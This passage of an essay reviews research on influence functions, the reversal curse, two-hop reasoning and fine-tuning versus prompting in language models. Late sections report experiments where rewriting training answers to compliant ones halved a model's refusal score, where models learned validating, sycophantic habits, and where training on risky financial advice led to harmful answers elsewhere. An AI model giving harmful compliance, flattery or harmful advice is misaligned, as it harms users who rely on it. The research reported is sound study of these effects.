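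Putting both premises in one training sample, as in "A is bigger than B, B is bigger than C", partly fixed the failure on size, but putting them in the prompt worked better. Phi-3 then got the direction of the causal chain right and did better on set membership, though word order still mattered much more than it should. According to the paper's introduction, prompting satisfies all the desired properties. The results section says only that it satisfies "more of" them, which fits the set-membership result better.

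The paper also contradicts itself about symmetry. It calls the fine-tuned Phi-3 matrices generally asymmetrical, but later describes influence from training as symmetric and influence from prompting as asymmetric. Its chart of symmetry by domain shows only that training gave less asymmetry than prompting.

### Why two short steps do not make a chain

If the steps were short and used plain gradient descent, Phi-3 could not have chained the facts. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for the two premises and gⱼ the gradient for a test sentence. After one step on each premise,

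influence on the test sentence ≈ η g₁ · gⱼ + η g₂ · gⱼ

The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, but the two premises together imply "A belongs to C" even though neither supports it on its own.

The formula also predicts the control's result. Before training, the model is no more likely to connect A with B than with D, because all of them are random made-up words. Averaged over many draws of words, "B belongs to C" must therefore have the same first-order effect on "A belongs to C" as "D belongs to C" does. The two columns of the invented table would match, even for a model that reasoned perfectly from a prompt. Any benefit from having both premises would have to come from terms proportional to η², which are tiny when the steps are short.

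When a single sample contains both premises, however, the model predicts C with A already in its context, and one training step can directly make C more likely after A. Joining two unlinked facts in one sample might have the same effect, so the partial fix doesn't show that Phi-3 chained the premises.

This argument doesn't cover long training runs, in which the first fact can change how the model learns the second. These runs are a fairer test of whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights.

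### Word order and the reversal curse

Even a single fact can be hard for a model to use in reverse order. Grosse and colleagues noticed this in 2023, when they found that the texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was" mentioned the office before the name.

To test whether the order of a name and its description mattered, the researchers invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and estimated the influence of different sentences on the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. Putting the name first sharply reduced the influence. Removing the mention of the presidency from the reversed sentence then barely changed its influence, so the remaining influence came from Pfaff's name rather than the fact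 that he was president.

Translation showed the same pattern. Grosse and colleagues report that, for an English-to-Mandarin example, swapping the order of the two languages in the influential texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, however, it fell from 0.116 to 0.030, about a factor of four. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020.

They suggest that the lower layers of a transformer, the type of network used in these models, represent the words it has already read, and the upper layers work out the next word. Learning to produce "Zorald Pfaff" would then change different weights from learning what to say after it. They caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the final weights, so full training might still generalise across word orders.

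The next month, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure in actual fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. All paraphrases of a given fact used the same order, either name first or description first.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
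|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

They also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set and found no detectable difference. This comparison is close to a test of influence, and it rules out the possibility that the model had learned the reverse fact but too weakly to output it. Adding other facts to the training set in both orders, to show the model that facts are reversible, did not help. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

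Berglund and colleagues' test on facts about real celebrities is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and sentences that start with the parent may be rare there.

A model should not reverse every statement. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington, but "a klarbu is a pimjon" doesn't mean that a pimjon is a klarbu. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two terms can test for an invalid inference. A model with the reversal curse could therefore pass a test of set membership by never reversing anything.

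Later work found that the curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions on a task where Llama answered none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little evidence that such methods teach a model a single fact it can use in both directions. The models seemed to store each direction separately.

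### Combining facts from separate documents

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested chains with much longer training. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born, which takes two steps, or hops, to answer.

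The training data covered 693 pairs of facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer two-hop questions. The test used the other 243 pairs.

The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two models whose losses the team could measure, the loss on the correct city was about the same as the loss on a randomly chosen city.

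Three changes led to some correct direct answers from Llama 3 8B:

- Both facts appeared in the same training document.
- Both facts appeared in the prompt, along with ten unrelated pairs.
- The second fact came from pretraining. For example, the model learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then answered questions about Scala's real creator. Its accuracy on such two-hop questions was about 20%, compared with about 65% on questions about the real facts alone.

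The third result shows that a model can sometimes chain facts it learned separately. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why this chaining worked only when the second fact was real, but later experiments suggest a reason.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on symbolic facts and some two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only on its own. A real fact about Scala has probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including some that used it as a second hop, whereas a newly invented fact has not.

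In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in ordinary language. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. When people in this group were left out of fine-tuning, the model answered at best 76% of two-hop questions about them correctly. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, it never answered more than 2% of two-hop questions correctly, although it answered 82% of single-fact questions about them in the same experiment.

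### Why the prompt is different

Attention lets a transformer use information from earlier in the text as it processes each new word. If the prompt contains both facts about Russ and Hay, the model can use attention to find "Hay" in the sentence about Russ and then "Showing" in the sentence about Hay. It combines the facts when it needs them, even though it has never seen them together before.

When the facts are stored in the weights, one set of updates makes "Hay" likely after a question about Russ's spouse, and another makes "Showing" likely after a question about Hay's birthplace. To answer the two-hop question directly, the network must retrieve "Hay" and use it to retrieve "Showing" before it outputs a word. Training on the separate facts never required the network to do this.

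Balesni and colleagues suggest that the internal representation that helps a model output "Hay" may be unsuitable for looking up another fact. Writing out the intermediate step avoids this problem because "Hay" becomes part of the text, which the model processes like any other word.

Another possible explanation is that the network stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so it can't look them up in the right order. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts. Direct answers were still no better than chance.

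Zhang and colleagues' analysis fits the idea of a mismatch. In their small model, the lower layers correctly retrieved the intermediate item, but training on single facts had mostly taught the upper layers to turn a retrieved answer into an output, not to look up another fact. Running the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could use the same weights as the first, substantially improved the model's performance on the chains it had previously failed.

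### The same facts in training and in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts through fine-tuning and through the prompt, whereas many comparisons of the two methods use different data for each. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the dataset in the prompt, usually in full. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because many facts appeared more than once and very long prompts made the model perform worse.

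They used four main datasets:

- **Reversal curse:** 3,600 examples about the fictional celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment.
- **Simple reversals:** 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different introductions. The test asked whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
- **Simple syllogisms:** 69 pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose among six statements about yomp and troff.
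- **Semantic structure:** 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real relations but with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The semantic dataset's four test splits tested whether the model could recognise rephrased facts, reverse facts, combine facts into syllogisms, and draw conclusions about categories for which the training data gave only the parent category. The wrong answers were hard to rule out because they used real properties of other categories.

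Lampinen and colleagues scored each model by which answer option it assigned the highest probability, without including the options in the prompt. They present the scores as bar charts, and the table summarises their descriptions of the results.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Near zero | Nearly perfect | About as high as in the prompt |
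| Simple reversals | Weaker than the prompt | Somewhat better | Strong improvement |
| Simple syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still overall |
| Semantic reversals and syllogisms | Reversals above chance | Better on both | Often better than the prompt |
| Semantic held-out categories | Poor | Barely better | Still difficult |

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Whatever the description, it always preferred names it had learned to produce during training. The correct names had appeared only at the start of the training sentences, so the model had learned which words tend to come last instead of which person fits the description.

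Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the semantic dataset, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. Some syllogisms may have been easy because the right answer resembled the word patterns in the premises. Neither result necessarily means that the model followed the logic.

The last column of the table shows the effect of what Lampinen and colleagues call dataset augmentation. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset along with one document and asked it to infer what followed from them together. They then added the generated text to the fine-tuning data.

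Augmentation improved results across the main tests and even helped the model recognise rephrased facts. But the added text often stated conclusions already worked out in the prompt. Fine-tuning stored those conclusions, so the model still didn't have to combine separate facts from its weights.

With augmented data, training on each sentence separately also worked better than training on whole documents. When a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can easily predict the second version from the first, so it learns little from the second.

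### When the prompt does not help

The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning depends on the model and the words. Gemini did worse with facts in the prompt when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with facts in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random on two-hop problems when the prompt contains irrelevant facts. A small transformer they trained on such problems also guessed at first, then abruptly learned to solve them all.

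*Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all the necessary facts in the prompt and found that combining them was still the main source of errors. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a simpler test. Its seven-sentence prompt gave three people's birth years and the names of others born in each of those years, then ended with a question about the birth year of one of the others. When they had to answer without writing out their steps, models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

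Fine-tuning can even work better than prompting when the task is to learn a pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages that had grammar but no meaning. They tested whether a model gave a lower loss to new grammatical strings than to strings with one error. This test is a fairer way to compare fine-tuning with prompting than raw loss, which the prompt itself can change.

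The score was the probability that a model ranks a grammatical string above an ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning was better in most comparisons with equal numbers of examples, although a few models did almost as well from the prompt.

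The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after training. Both methods then performed about equally, and they did well only on the grammar most similar to the original. Prompting was more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and worked worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining. This matches Lampinen and colleagues' result with nonsense names and suggests that made-up words may make prompting look worse than it is. But the experiment doesn't test logical inference, since the models had to learn patterns from many examples rather than combine two facts.

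### Programs learned from their code

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible counterexample to the claim that models can't use what they learn in fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on the code of short programs with made-up names, then asked for a program's output without showing the code again. One program, called Blaankle, doubles a number and returns its absolute value. A model that has only learned which words appear together can't answer correctly for a new number.

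The most successful method had two stages. In the first, the models trained on the code of 100 programs along with worked examples of running them. In the second, they trained on the code of another 100 programs without any examples. Qwen3-14B then gave the right output for programs in the second group 37% of the time, up from 0% before training. Either stage alone led to little or no success.

The first stage seems to teach the model how code relates to behaviour, so that later training on code alone has a useful effect. The design resembles Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable definitions, in which an earlier round of training also changed what a model learned from later text. Matelsky and colleagues had proposed training models to improve their influence functions, and this result suggests that such training could work.

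After the first stage, training on one program's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of running it. Code also worked better than descriptions in ordinary language, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Sentences about klarbus may therefore be a harder case than code.

The models could also run combinations of two programs they had learned separately, which is closer to chaining two facts. But they usually had to write out the steps, which may have let them put each program's behaviour into the text before using it. Only GPT-4o had some success without written steps. Running a program from memory was also less reliable than running it with the code in the prompt.

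## What violations show about a model's ability to generalise

Matelsky and colleagues concluded from Phi-3's failures that "popular models cannot generalize or perform logic in the way they appear to". Their experiments with fine-tuning on one sentence don't support so broad a claim, mainly because the effects of separate examples need not add up to the behaviour of a model trained on all of them.

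### The argument in steps

Matelsky and colleagues don't lay out their reasoning formally, but it seems to be:

1. The influence of single examples lacks the properties that a good learner's influence should have.
2. Fine-tuning builds a model's behaviour out of the influences of single examples.
3. So when a fine-tuned model appears to generalise or reason, it isn't really doing so.

They call fine-tuned networks "basically lookup machines" that do not think or reason, and cite as support a 2020 paper in which Pedro Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. A kernel machine answers by comparing a new input with its training examples and adding up the weighted results.

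They also concede that fine-tuned models generally appear quite good, despite how bad the influences look. They explain this by saying that large datasets and information in the prompt somehow make performance good anyway. This weakens the argument, because if more examples can do that, then a model trained on many examples can do things that nobody would expect from each example's influence.

### How far the Phi-3 results reach

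The language results come from one model with 3.8 billion parameters, released in 2024. The steps were tiny, and the loss covered whole sentences, including the spelling of the made-up words.

The experiment also used only ten draws of words, which is few given the "massive variance" between them. The standard error of their average is about a third of the standard deviation between draws, so a preference for the right conclusion would have to be about two-thirds of that standard deviation to stand out clearly from zero. Phi-3 could therefore have had a modest preference that the experiment missed.

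Nobody appears to have published a replication on a larger or newer model, but there are hints that the results might differ. Sindlinger and colleagues found that with more training data, fewer of the top-ranked sentences for "The boy hurt himself" contained a reflexive pronoun, while more had a related structure, as in "the boy hurt his knee". They note that earlier work also found more abstract patterns of influence at larger scale. But their models were all smaller than Phi-3, so this is weak evidence about the largest models.

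GPT-3 and GPT-4o also had trouble with reversed and chained facts after much longer fine-tuning, so these failures are not limited to Phi-3 or to tiny steps. It is reasonable to conclude that single-example influence often lacks the logical properties on the list, but not that it lacks them in every model.

### Two facts that work only together

Suppose a simple network predicts whether a klarbu has a greev by multiplying two weights. Weight *a* links klarbus to pimjons, and weight *b* links pimjons to greevs. Both start at 0, and fully learning either fact raises its weight to 1.

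| Facts learned | *a* | *b* | Output (*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A klarbu is a pimjon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All pimjons have a greev | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on either fact alone leaves the output at 0, but training on both raises it to 1. An influence matrix measured at the starting weights would have a zero for each fact, so adding the two entries would predict no change from training on both.

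Influence also depends on what the network has already learned. At the starting weights, the fact about pimjons has no influence on the output. Once the network has learned that a klarbu is a pimjon, the same fact raises the output by 1.

When training takes short steps, this kind of combined effect between weights barely changes the output. If each weight moves by 0.1, the output rises to 0.01, and if each moves by a millionth, it rises by a trillionth.

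This example shows that two influences can both be zero even when their joint effect is large. It doesn't show that Phi-3 would have succeeded with more training, because the network here was built to chain the two facts, whereas the language models in the previous section often failed to chain facts they had learned separately.

Influences still add up in one sense, because the total change in a text's loss over a training run is exactly the sum of the changes at each step. But each change has to be measured at the weights the model had just before that step, which all the earlier examples had altered. The comparisons in Domingos's kernel machine likewise accumulate over the whole training run. Matelsky and colleagues measured every influence from the same starting point, so we can't simply sum their matrices to get the behaviour of a model trained on all the sentences.

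### When the influence of a group is the sum of its parts

Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing many examples by adding up their individual influences. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that these sums correlated surprisingly well with the real effects of removing groups, though the predicted sizes could be far off. They also showed theoretically that the correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

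Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. Two near-duplicates may each look very useful, yet adding both helps about as much as adding one. Their formula for adding a group of examples therefore includes a correction:

fall in loss ≈ sum of individual influences − ½ × sum of overlaps

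The second sum covers every ordered pair of examples, including each example paired with itself. An overlap is positive when two examples change the model in similar ways and so partly duplicate each other. It can be negative when they complement each other. In the klarbu network, if the loss is minus the output, the individual influences are 0 and the overlap between the two facts is −1. The sum counts this pair twice, once in each order, so the formula correctly gives a fall of 1.

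Heo and colleagues tested the correction on small models by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. The correction raised the rank correlation with the real effects by up to 0.67. They then used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. The table gives the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average over all seven tasks.

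| How the examples were chosen | GSM8K | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| Influence corrected for overlap | 52.7 | 66.9 |

The examples that looked best individually made a worse training set than randomly chosen ones. The two influence methods differed only in the correction, so much of the harm probably came from choosing examples that duplicated one another.

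*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) provides the best evidence for additivity. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instructions and calculated each example's exact influence over the whole run. They removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained with the same seed. The summed influences predicted the resulting losses with a rank correlation of 0.97. Earlier methods did no better than guessing, so some apparent failures of additivity may be errors in estimating individual influences.

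This result requires training to be "smooth", which means roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines aren't smooth, although researchers can often modify them. Removing 1% of the data is also a small change, and a straight line that approximates a curve well near one point can be far off elsewhere. Influences that predict the effect of a 1% removal may therefore not explain how the whole dataset produced the model.

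Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how far the approximation extends by training small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. A model with 152 million parameters still solved all 200 add-then-multiply test problems, which used numbers within the range it had trained on.

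Influences calculated with the MAGIC method predicted the effects of removing data well over stretches of 100 training steps, with typical rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Over the full run of a smaller model, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.22, no better than chance. The full-run calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store, and Lee and colleagues had to cap them, which may have caused some of the failure.

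The dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which determines the influence of one short step, had a near-zero correlation with the retraining results even over the short stretches. So a model can generalise to a new order of operations even when its one-step influences are almost useless for identifying which data it needs.

Removing a whole category of data had a much clearer effect. Lee and colleagues continued training from a point where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. When they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text at random, the model solved 148 of the 200 test problems. When they instead removed all the worked examples, which also made up 3,200 blocks, it solved none. Yet the influence scores of the worked examples averaged close to zero, because some blocks helped and others did harm. *Groups Don't Move as One* notes that a total near zero can mean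 either that every effect is weak or that strong effects cancel. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to present its answers.

Interactions can even link facts about different things. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that supported certain facts, some wrong answers about other facts became right. They suggest that a model could, for example, correctly name "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" was no longer a competing answer.

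### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

If influence scores describe what each example contributes to a model, they should predict the effect of changing the data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by making different changes to the same influential examples.

They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, an influence function ranked the examples by their estimated effect on abstention. Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples that should encourage it most, which they call "helpful", and the 1,600 that should discourage it most, which they call "harmful". They then retrained the model after one of these changes:

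- deleting the selected examples;
- doubling their weight in the loss;
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers with abstentions;
- keeping the questions but replacing the answers with statements of willingness to comply.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Replacing the answers with abstentions worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

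| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Adding 1,600 abstentions to the data would probably increase abstention no matter which examples contained them, so the important comparison is with rewriting random examples. Rewriting influential examples had a larger effect in every model. Precision usually fell, so some of the extra abstention was unwarranted, but the gains were largest on the kinds of question used to compute the scores.

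Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. These are the scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which the model trained on the original data scored 84.1 and higher is safer:

| Change to the data | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Weight doubled | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
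| Answers replaced with compliance | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples should have made the model safer, but its safety score fell by 2.5 points. Doubling the weight of the "harmful" examples raised the score by 2.2 points. Changes this small could be noise, but they don't support the predictions. Replacing the "helpful" answers with compliant ones cut the score in half.

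The scores were therefore good at finding examples where new answers would have a large effect, but they poorly predicted the effect of removing or strengthening the old answers. This is odd because an influence function estimates the effect of changing an example's weight, not of rewriting its answer, which changes the gradient. One possible reason is that the remaining examples train much the same behaviour, so deleting 2.5% of the data changes little, while rewriting the answers introduces something new.

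Luo and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the near-perfect predictions from Ilyas and Engstrom, because the experiments differed. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random examples, used exact influences and measured loss. Luo and colleagues changed the examples with the most extreme approximate scores and counted how often the model abstained or refused. Anyone who uses influence to plan a change to training data should test that change and measure the behaviour they care about.

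Rosser and Lee reported similar trouble with deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid". They tried several methods of picking the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit, but deleting those examples generally worked no better than deleting a random 10%, with refusal the main exception.

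Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though some were weaker and refusal didn't increase. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned many of these habits as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers could bring them out. If so, looking for the few examples that taught each habit would be a mistake.

But influence estimates did poorly even when particular examples were responsible. In a separate test, half the fine-tuning data consisted of risky financial advice, which made the model give harmful answers to other questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting half the data at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, and deleting the half with the highest influence scores lowered it to 12.2%. When another language model read the examples and chose which to delete, the rate fell to zero.

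### From one update to reasoning in general

Matelsky and colleagues' experiments contain a counterexample to their conclusion. When the facts were in the prompt, Phi-3 got the direction of a causal chain right, using weights produced by gradient training. If steps without logical influence could never build a model that follows logic, Phi-3 should have failed with the facts in the prompt too. Its influences might have been more logical earlier in training, but short steps of plain gradient descent have nearly symmetric influence at any stage. So symmetry, at least, doesn't prevent a model from learning relations that have a direction.

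A model that works by lookup may still generalise well, depending on what it treats as similar. If it compared sentences by their logical structure, it could give good answers to new problems, even if each answer was a weighted sum over stored examples.

The strongest evidence is that a single brief training step on a new fact usually doesn't make the fact's logical consequences more likely in the way a good reasoner would want. The experiments found this for Phi-3, though their sample was small and the result depends on how they measured loss. The arithmetic of short steps is a reason to expect some of the same failures in other models.

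Fine-tuning on many examples has more mixed results. Models often can't reverse or chain the new facts they learn this way. They do better when the training data includes inferences from those facts, and the small arithmetic model learned to handle an order of operations it had never been trained on. A developer can't predict which of these outcomes will occur from a single-example influence matrix, so they have to train on the full dataset and test the result.

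These experiments don't show that models can't reason in general, and by late 2026 that claim is hard to maintain. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified a proof that Anthropic's model Claude had found with guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge. This result doesn't show that one update spreads logically through a model, because a model can work through a proof in its context without changing its weights. The same model might still fail to conclude that a klarbu has a greev after one training step on each of the two facts.
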